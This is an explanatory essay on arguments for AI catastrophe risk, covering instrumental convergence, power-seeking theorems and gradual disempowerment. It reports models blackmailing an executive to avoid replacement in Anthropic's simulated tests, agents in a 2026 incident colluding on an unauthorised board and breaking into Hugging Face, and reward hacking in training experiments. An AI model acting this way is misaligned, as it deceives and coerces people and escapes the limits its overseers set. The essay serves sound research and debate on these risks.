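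Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from their different milestones. The AI Futures Project's milestone for coding is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. The institute's panel considered AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and management. The first could arrive many years before the second, and an AI system might become dangerous at some point between the two.

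## Why capable AI might act against human interests

An AI system could outperform most professionals at law, teaching and management without harming anyone. Its abilities would endanger humanity only if something directed them against people. A human owner could do that deliberately. Many researchers also worry that a system could act against people without being told to, because it pursues a goal that conflicts with people's own goals. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards in many different situations. A chess program has the goal of winning, whether or not it has feelings.

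The usual argument has four steps:

1. A highly capable AI system could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, staying in operation and having more resources make success more likely.
3. A capable system that plans ahead will therefore tend to protect itself and acquire resources.
4. People can switch the system off, and they need many of the same resources, so the system will come into conflict with them.

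In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the first step the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as independent, like perpendicular axes on a graph. He called the idea behind the second and third steps the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. Bostrom claims that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same instrumental goals.

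*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) limits the argument to systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve with power over people. This excludes a program that only forecasts the weather, which has no plans that power could help with. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but Carlsmith argues that a power-seeking system would be worse because it would try to defeat the people who wanted to contain it.

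### Intelligence and goals

A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same search, just as skilfully, to try to lose. According to the orthogonality thesis, ability and goals can also vary separately in minds that can do far more than play chess.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending it as a claim about possibility and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always sorted because the factory makes it that way. Similarly, the goals that AI systems are likely to have depend on how developers build the systems.

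Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their reconstruction, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and its second is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. They think a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, the broad kind that lets people ask whether a task is worth doing. But they think only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end, is compatible with almost any goal. A system that can question its goals might give up a foolish one, and a system that can't might be easier to control. If they are right, the two premises don't jointly support the conclusion, because each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence".

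An AI may need only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to achieve its goals, to be dangerous. Critch and Krueger's examples of unstoppable AI include a system that replicates too fast, and a system could be better than any human at hacking without ever questioning why it hacks. Even an AI that examined its own goal might approve of it, because reflection doesn't reliably change goals. A mother who asks whether her children are worth the trouble usually judges by values she already has and concludes that they are, and an AI might do the same.

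Müller and Cannon's argument would be stronger if there were moral truths that motivated anyone intelligent enough to grasp them. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether such truths exist. Releasing a superintelligence on the assumption that they do would be reckless, particularly since many clever people have thought hard about morality and still served terrible causes.

### Survival and resources as means

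Omohundro (2008) gave the best-known example of instrumental convergence, a robot built to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that the robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off.

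Bostrom's list of convergent means adds better technology, greater intelligence and the preservation of one's goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom as writing that even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. Such a system would not have to hate people to harm them, because people might be threats and their bodies are certainly resources.

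Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this argument treats three claims as one. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many of these agents will pursue power. The argument for existential risk depends on the strongest, that they will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state that seeks power won't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

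The chess robot illustrates the difference. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if left on, but there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off before it wins any. If it cares only about winning, it would disable the switch even if the work meant winning 50 fewer games, because removing the risk is worth 100 games on average. Now suppose it also cares about obeying its owners, and treats disobeying them as being as bad as winning 500 fewer games. It will then leave the switch alone, even though staying on would still help it win.

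This restraint depends on the stakes. If the robot expected to win a million games, disabling the switch would be worth 100,000 of them, which would outweigh a concern for obedience worth 500. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and agrees that AI with such goals would be dangerous. AI that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment from the start would also be dangerous. But he denies anyone has shown that developers are likely to build and release either kind of system.

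Gallow adds that pursuing power has drawbacks. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many things, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't think the money is worth the time. If an AI system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery. A defender of Bostrom can reply that few useful goals are so quick to achieve. A system that ran a company for ten years would have much longer to benefit from extra resources.

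Whether a rational AI would preserve its goals is also disputed. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, a chess robot resists anyone who tries to make it enjoy draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require this resistance, because a robot that gives up chess no longer has chess as its goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. One reply in a LessWrong discussion of the paper is that developers will probably build systems that protect their present goals anyway, since people are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI that isn't.

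### How training can produce goals nobody chose

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour with rewards during training, rather than writing in a goal as a programmer writes a scoring rule into a chess program. This can go wrong because the reward is flawed, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from a good one. Thorstad describes one experiment for each problem.

In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent in a simulated garden to water tomatoes, and rewarded it for having as few dry tomatoes as possible in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Training worked as designed, but the researchers had rewarded the appearance of a watered garden. For example, suppose the agent loses one point per step for each dry tomato it sees, and even the most diligent watering leaves three tomatoes dry at a time. An agent that waters diligently then loses three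 points per step, while an agent with a bucket over its head sees no tomatoes and loses none.

In another experiment, the reward was adequate, but the agent still learned an unintended goal. Researchers trained it to open chests, which required keys. Suppose that each training level has three keys and ten chests. An agent that only wants to open chests should pick up every key it finds and open three chests. An agent that likes keys for their own sake, and treats chests as a lesser goal, should do the same, so both earn the same reward. On a level with ten keys and three chests, they behave differently. The real agent had learned to value keys as well as chests, and where keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

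The second problem is harder to find, because the system behaves as intended until circumstances change. Its developers can't easily look inside it to check, since researchers still struggle to interpret even current systems. A system that understood its situation might also have a reason to hide an unwanted goal until after its release.

Both of these agents were very simple, and neither was dangerous. Thorstad doubts that more capable systems will make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing understands instructions far better than an agent trained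 only on keys and chests.

This is good evidence that such systems know what people want, but weaker evidence about what they would do, because a fraudster can also explain why fraud is wrong. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) similarly distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to have the understanding without the motivation has to argue for this. But a chatbot's polite answer doesn't prove that they will have both.

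### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function sets the reward the agent receives in each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They set out to prove what optimal policies have in common under most reward functions.

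Suppose an agent has to make this choice:

- accept shutdown, and remain in the state "off" forever;
- stay on, and then pick one of three states, A, B or C, to remain in forever.

The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it heads for whichever state is worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. The state "off" is worth 4 in six of them, so accepting shutdown is optimal in those six and staying on is optimal in the other 18. If staying on led to 99 possible final states instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in only 1% of cases.

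The general proof swaps rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the rewards of "off" and A makes staying on the best choice. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so assignments that favour shutdown can't be in the majority, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

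Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction containing it keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that has stayed on and can choose between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power and is more often optimal.

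Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks hide some of the information an agent needs. They conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### What the theorems leave open

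Thorstad accepts the proofs but thinks they don't show that an AI would try to take over the world. A system whose only goal was to keep running might avoid shutdown by hiding a copy of itself, and leave people alone. Power as Turner and colleagues define it is also harmless in itself, because it means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

He then asks what would happen if designers replaced the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. For example, Dreamland might have 30 final states, in each of which the agent counts sheep forever in a slightly different way. The agent in the example above would then have 33 final states, 30 of them in Dreamland, so going there would be optimal for 91% of reward assignments. If real agents would go willingly, designers have an easy way to make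 them safe. If they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see all 30 states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown.

A defender of the argument could accept that last conclusion. An agent that cares about winning chess games would resist both Dreamland and being turned off, because neither would help it win. But it would resist because of what its goal is, as Omohundro said in 2008, and the theorem adds little to that.

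Thorstad's strongest objection is to the word "most". He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her values of −100, −150 and −500. Only six of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers favour helping her. It doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing made some arrangements much more likely than others. Training does the same for AI systems. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The tomato and key experiments show two ways developers can fail, but not how often they will fail or how badly.

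Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which choices her desires would make rational. In a one-off decision, her desires are as likely to favour the results of one act as those of any other. When she faces longer sequences of decisions and more options, Gallow finds only three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

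The bias towards preserving desires appears in a simple case. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. The three possible results are keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she is equally likely to prefer any of these, she keeps her desires two times out of three. The bias towards later choices works similarly. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits.

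Wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Nearly all her available plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would give her more choices, since other people constantly force her to make decisions. Gallow stresses that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

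Gallow's results refute the claim that instrumental reasoning alone makes catastrophe the default, but they don't show that random desires are safe. He proves that in a realistic choice between n acts, an agent with random desires has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. If the agent had four options and one would destroy humanity, the chance of it choosing that option would be at least one in eight. With 21 options, the minimum falls below one in a million, so the result settles very little about real decisions. Gallow concludes that people need to investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have.

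### Blackmail in simulated tests

In some of the best-known experiments on this question, published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and had an assigned goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company's new direction conflicted with this goal, that an executive was about to replace the model, and that the same executive was having an affair.

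Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the experimenters removed both the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, the models behaved properly. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

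Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but blackmailed anyway. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's refusal, because it shows that a model can recognise a moral reason and still act against it. The models had an assigned goal that they could no longer serve after being replaced, so blackmail was a means to that goal, much as resisting shutdown is for the chess robot. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that they valued their own survival.

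The scenario was also highly artificial. Anthropic deliberately left the models few good alternatives, and the affair was an obvious plot device, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply have continued the story. One result counts against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of trials where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a model's statements may not reflect what determines its behaviour. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no similar case in real use, and the rates are for models that are now more than a year old.

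### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents did real damage without permission. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

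These agents used means that nobody had approved to pursue a goal that people had given them, doing well on a test. This is a small-scale example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since access to another company's computers was useful and the agents took it. METR's finding gives no sign that they wanted this access for anything beyond the test. The 700 attackers are also much weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be, because similar models that read one another's messages are likely to make similar choices.

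A sceptic could call both episodes failures of testing and containment. Anthropic wrote a scenario in which blackmail was the obvious next move. OpenAI told its agents to hack, and the barriers around the test didn't hold. Those agents may never have learned that other companies' computers were off limits, which would explain their behaviour without any hidden ambition. On this view, developers need stronger isolation, clearer limits on targets and scoring systems that agents can't reach.

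The sceptic is right that better barriers would probably have prevented the attack. But while weak barriers explain how the agents could get into Hugging Face, they don't explain why hundreds of them tried. The attack is therefore evidence about what the agents were inclined to do, as well as about poor security.

Later evidence could help decide between these explanations. Agents that care only about a score should have no use for stolen access once the test is over, whereas agents with a lasting aim to hold power would keep or conceal access that no longer served any task, and would do so across unrelated assignments. Power-seeking agents would also have a reason to behave well whenever they thought someone was watching, so a clean record in tests would be only weak evidence that an agent had no such aim. Agents without any lasting aim could still do great harm if they treated every safeguard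 as an obstacle to their current task.

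## Misuse, competition and gradual loss of control

AI could cause a catastrophe even if every AI system did what its owner told it to do. An owner could use a system to attack or dominate others, and many systems working for rival owners could together produce a result that none of the owners wanted. Someone who rejects every argument about power-seeking AI may therefore still find an AI catastrophe plausible.

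Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI to involve many systems and many owners, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one person can hand over important work to one powerful system, its makers can earn money by selling copies, rivals will try to imitate it, and outsiders will want a share of the control. Their example of how such systems might interact is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices fell by about 9% within the day. Prices regained most of the loss within the hour, after an exchange's safety mechanism paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. Recovery was possible partly because this mechanism was outside the trading programs and could stop them.

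### How people could release unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger sort the ways of releasing AI that humanity can't survive by what its developers knew and intended:

- Uncoordinated development: several groups each contribute something, and nobody is responsible for the whole. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because each benefits from its own emissions.
- Unrecognised prepotence: the developers don't realise that the system is, or will become, unstoppable.
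- Unrecognised misalignment: the developers know that it is unstoppable but wrongly believe that people can live with the results.
- Involuntary deployment: the developers know that it is dangerous, but someone releases it by accident or steals it, or the system gets out by itself.
- Voluntary deployment: the developers release it on purpose.

Testing can make unrecognised dangers harder to detect. Suppose a company builds 100 systems, 20 of which have a dangerous ability, and its tests catch 18 of those but can't detect the ability in the other two. If the ability also makes a system more useful, and the company releases the most useful system that passed, it will probably release one of those two.

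A system can also become unsurvivable without changing. Critch and Krueger give the example of a conflict that destroys people's resources or ability to cooperate, so that they can no longer cope with a system they used to manage.

All five routes end in extinction by definition, because Critch and Krueger consider only AI that humanity can't survive. The same mistakes with a weaker system would cause a recoverable disaster. A thief who stole today's best model might use it to shut down hospitals for a month, but engineers could repair the hospitals' computers.

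### Deliberate misuse

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but Critch and Krueger suggest three other motives for deliberately releasing a dangerous AI system. People who are indifferent to human survival might release one in pursuit of another aim. A military or terrorist group might release one to threaten its enemies, mistakenly believing it could control the system. Others might be persuaded by a bad moral argument, possibly one that an AI system gave them.

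AI could also help people make other weapons. Suppose one person in 10 million would release a deadly pathogen if they knew how. If 10,000 specialists know how, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, it is 10. Giving a dangerous ability to more people can therefore matter even if nearly all of them are harmless. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker would still need. AI might also help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

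Humanity could recover from most such attacks, however terrible they were. The RAND team thought even well-designed pathogens would have difficulty reaching isolated communities. An attack would cause an existential catastrophe only if it left too few people to rebuild, or if a further disaster killed the survivors.

Governments have far more resources than terrorists, but their leaders usually want to survive, so a mistake during a crisis may be a greater danger than a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI could leave room for people to disobey. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The paper suggests that each country insist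 that its adversaries keep humans in control. A country might trust enemy officers very little but still prefer them to a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion.

### Races and dependence

Critch and Krueger also describe social conditions that would make a dangerous release more likely, such as a race in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both test their systems for safety, or both skip the tests, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips them, its chance rises to 80%. Each company that skips them adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion and everyone else $10 trillion.

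A company gains $28 billion on average by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, each can expect $46 billion instead of the $50 billion it would get if both tested, and everyone else faces an average loss of $400 billion. A law requiring both to test would therefore benefit the companies as well as everyone else. Such rules are easier to agree on when there are few competitors and they can check on one another.

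Another dangerous condition is economic displacement, in which AI leaves people with little to offer in trade. Critch and Krueger imagine "autonomous corporations" that operate without people and gradually take over finance, manufacturing and mining. If these companies could get everything they needed from one another, people would lose their bargaining power. The companies' pollution and use of resources might then make the planet uninhabitable, even though no one had designed the machine economy as a whole. Governments could prevent this as long as they could still close the companies or seize their property. The loss would become permanent if the companies could protect and maintain themselves without anyone's consent.

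People might also become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them. Critch and Krueger call this enfeeblement, and they worry that a less capable generation would mismanage the dangerous technologies it inherited. They recommend tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly warns that citizens who let chatbots form their political opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. It recommends that AI offer several options rather than one, and that people have to opt in to using it.

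People should be able to recover from enfeeblement alone, since children can learn skills their parents never had. Recovery would be much harder if nobody were left to teach the skills, or if society couldn't survive without AI for the years it would take to learn them. People also have to be able to discuss the danger, and Critch and Krueger fear that too many false alarms, or a division along party lines, could make this difficult.

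### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to that of greenhouse gases, where each emission makes little difference but the total changes the climate.

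Her main example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040 and named after the initials of the problems it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and rights infringement. AI produces so much convincing propaganda and fake evidence that people can no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while laboratories with little expertise develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies monitor their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

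The collapse then happens in stages:

1. A cyberattack disables power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems make more mistakes in these unfamiliar conditions, which disrupts healthcare and communications further.
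5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each stage is believable, but the scenario doesn't explain why nobody could ever rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a local failure could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy, for example, was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic.

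The collapse could become permanent if the wars killed nearly everyone, or if the survivors couldn't industrialise again. Some people worry that they couldn't, because earlier generations have used up most of the easily reached coal and metal ore. But survivors would have scrap metal, books and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible, so it is far from certain that they would fail.

Kasirzadeh's argument is more convincing as an account of how AI could worsen other risks. Suppose there are five major cyberattacks on power grids in a century, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global collapse. The total chance of collapse is then about 0.5%. If distrust, unemployment and political conflict raise the chance from each attack to 1 in 20, the total rises to about 23%, even with the same number of attacks. AI could also make societies more resilient, for example by finding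 faults in the grid before attackers do, so it might raise or lower the overall risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without either a takeover or a collapse. Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, is among the contributors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human labour and thought.
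2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, competition will push institutions to replace them.
3. Institutions that need people less will respond less to what people want.
4. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in others, because wealth can buy political power, for instance, and political power can change who becomes wealthy.
5. People could eventually lose nearly all influence over their future, with no way to regain it.

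Strikes illustrate the first premise, since they work only if the employer needs the workers. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. But they look after many people who do none of these things, including young children and people too ill to work, so laws and compassion matter too. Nobody knows how well these would protect people if *everyone* were economically unnecessary, because no such society has existed.

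On the second premise, a country could decide by law to keep people in important roles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that law will be a key way to maintain such commitments under competition, even for jobs AI would do better, such as running the Federal Reserve or distributing welfare benefits. But one country's laws don't bind its rivals. If a country that replaced its workers grew by 10% a year and one that kept them grew by 2%, the first country's economy would grow nearly tenfold relative to the second's in 30 years. Its armed forces might eventually become too strong for the second country to resist. An international agreement would remove much of this pressure, if countries could verify that others were complying.

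The third premise has attracted the most criticism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted online, points out that people will still own companies, land and shares after they stop earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income from their work will go to human owners. If they do earn money, governments can tax it and give the proceeds to citizens. If the economy grew tenfold and citizens received only a tenth of its income, together they would still have as much as the whole economy produces today.

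Ownership is a good reason to doubt that people would become poor, if someone enforces property rights and distributes the money. Many people own almost nothing, so they would depend entirely on the government for income. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, compares such a government to those of oil-rich states that have less reason to serve their citizens because they don't rely on taxing their work. It recommends introducing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

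The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Saudi citizens have free public healthcare but can't vote out their rulers, which suggests that people may keep their comforts without having much power. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and still has one, which supports the advice to act early.

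*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI might do less economic harm than taxing people, because AI systems may not choose leisure over work when taxed. But a vote is only effective if officials obey the result. At present, a government that ignored an election might face strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that refused orders. Such a government could ignore these threats if machines did the work and kept order. Research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* also found that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences.

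Personal AI advisers might help citizens defend their interests. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests that they could increase the influence of small shareholders, who often lack the time to study every vote. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such advisers, but one of the group argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments will have better ones. Today, a person suing a large company can sometimes outwit its lawyers because both sides rely on human brains. A cheap AI adviser would be less likely to outwit the most expensive one.

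In the post's hypothetical example, individuals hold 60% of the power in today's world, and corporations and states hold 20% each. If AI made individuals twice as effective but corporations and states ten times as effective, individuals' share would fall to 23%. They could do more than before but would have much less say in what happened. The author concludes that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

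AI could also change which ideas survive in a culture. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which has held back those that harm their believers. The Shakers, an American religious group that forbade its members to have children, once had several thousand members and now have only a few. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI could remove this limit by spreading such ideas itself. It expects people to resist, however, because they will still choose what to watch and read, and will copy those who are visibly doing well. This assumes that their preferences remain their own. If AI products shape what people want from childhood, their choices may do little to stop harmful ideas from spreading.

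Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, challenges the fourth premise. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and assume people would hardly resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, so a failure in one need not spread to the others.

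Resistance is likely, but it may not work for long. The writers could pressure film studios because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that kind of power. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Protests would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when the danger was harder to see. In Kasirzadeh's account, resistance leads governments to increase surveillance.

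Whether gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on how far it went. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route to absolute disempowerment, with AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. People can regain lost influence as long as they can still change the law and enforce it. The loss becomes permanent when AI controls the means of enforcement and no group of people could take them back.

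*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the process would probably not go that far if AI systems were truthful and did what their owners wanted. The heads of the leading companies and countries could ask their AI advisers what was going to happen, and a few dozen people should be able to agree to prevent their own downfall. The author guesses that everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

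The notes also describe a more worrying case, with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. Truthful advice is still available, but most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down future dangers. People who object lose money and status, and no small group can stop this.

### Lasting concentration of power

If a few people kept control of AI while everyone else lost influence, the result might be a dictatorship. It could develop gradually, as ownership became more concentrated, or suddenly, if someone used AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have usually needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leadership but failed within three days, partly because soldiers refused to attack the Russian parliament. Machines under the plotters' control would not have refused unless their designers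 had made them able to.

Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, supporters desert, the public rebels or a foreign army invades. AI could make the first three less likely to end the regime by carrying out a dead ruler's instructions, replacing officials who might be disloyal and monitoring everyone. To be safe from invasion, the regime would also have to control the whole world or be much stronger than its rivals.

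A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI reduced the annual chance of falling to 0.01%, the regime's chance of lasting that long would be about 90%. Even then, it would survive for only 10,000 years on average, a tiny part of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. The loss would be permanent only if the regime were far more stable, if similar regimes kept replacing it, or if it ended in human extinction.

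## Combining the steps into an overall probability

An AI catastrophe would require several uncertain steps, so one way to estimate the overall risk is to give each step a probability and multiply them. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for one route, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose 2070 because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right.

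### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate covers only advanced AI systems that make plans and understand what they could achieve with power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

| Step (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
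| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

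Carlsmith gives reasons for doubt at each stage. Companies might do most jobs with collections of narrow systems that don't plan. Safe systems might not be so hard to build, because training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking could help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many faults. But a system might pretend to be safe, or its developers might overestimate their control over a very profitable system.

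A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so people would have to ignore or mishandle those warnings for damage to reach that scale. Even after such a disaster, governments could recall products, pass laws and agree on bans. Accidents have led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power than they might have, for example. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for people to learn from one failure before the next, or if cautious developers lost business to reckless ones.

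Each figure in the middle column assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage applies only to a world in which people can build APS systems, badly want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. It is not Carlsmith's estimate of the overall chance that AI will do that much harm by 2070. Multiplying overall chances as if they were conditional ones makes the total too low. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, a third of the cricket matches on rainy days end early, and no others do. Then 10% of all matches end early. Someone who multiplied the 30% chance of rain by this 10% would get 3%, which is too low because the 10% already accounts for the dry days.

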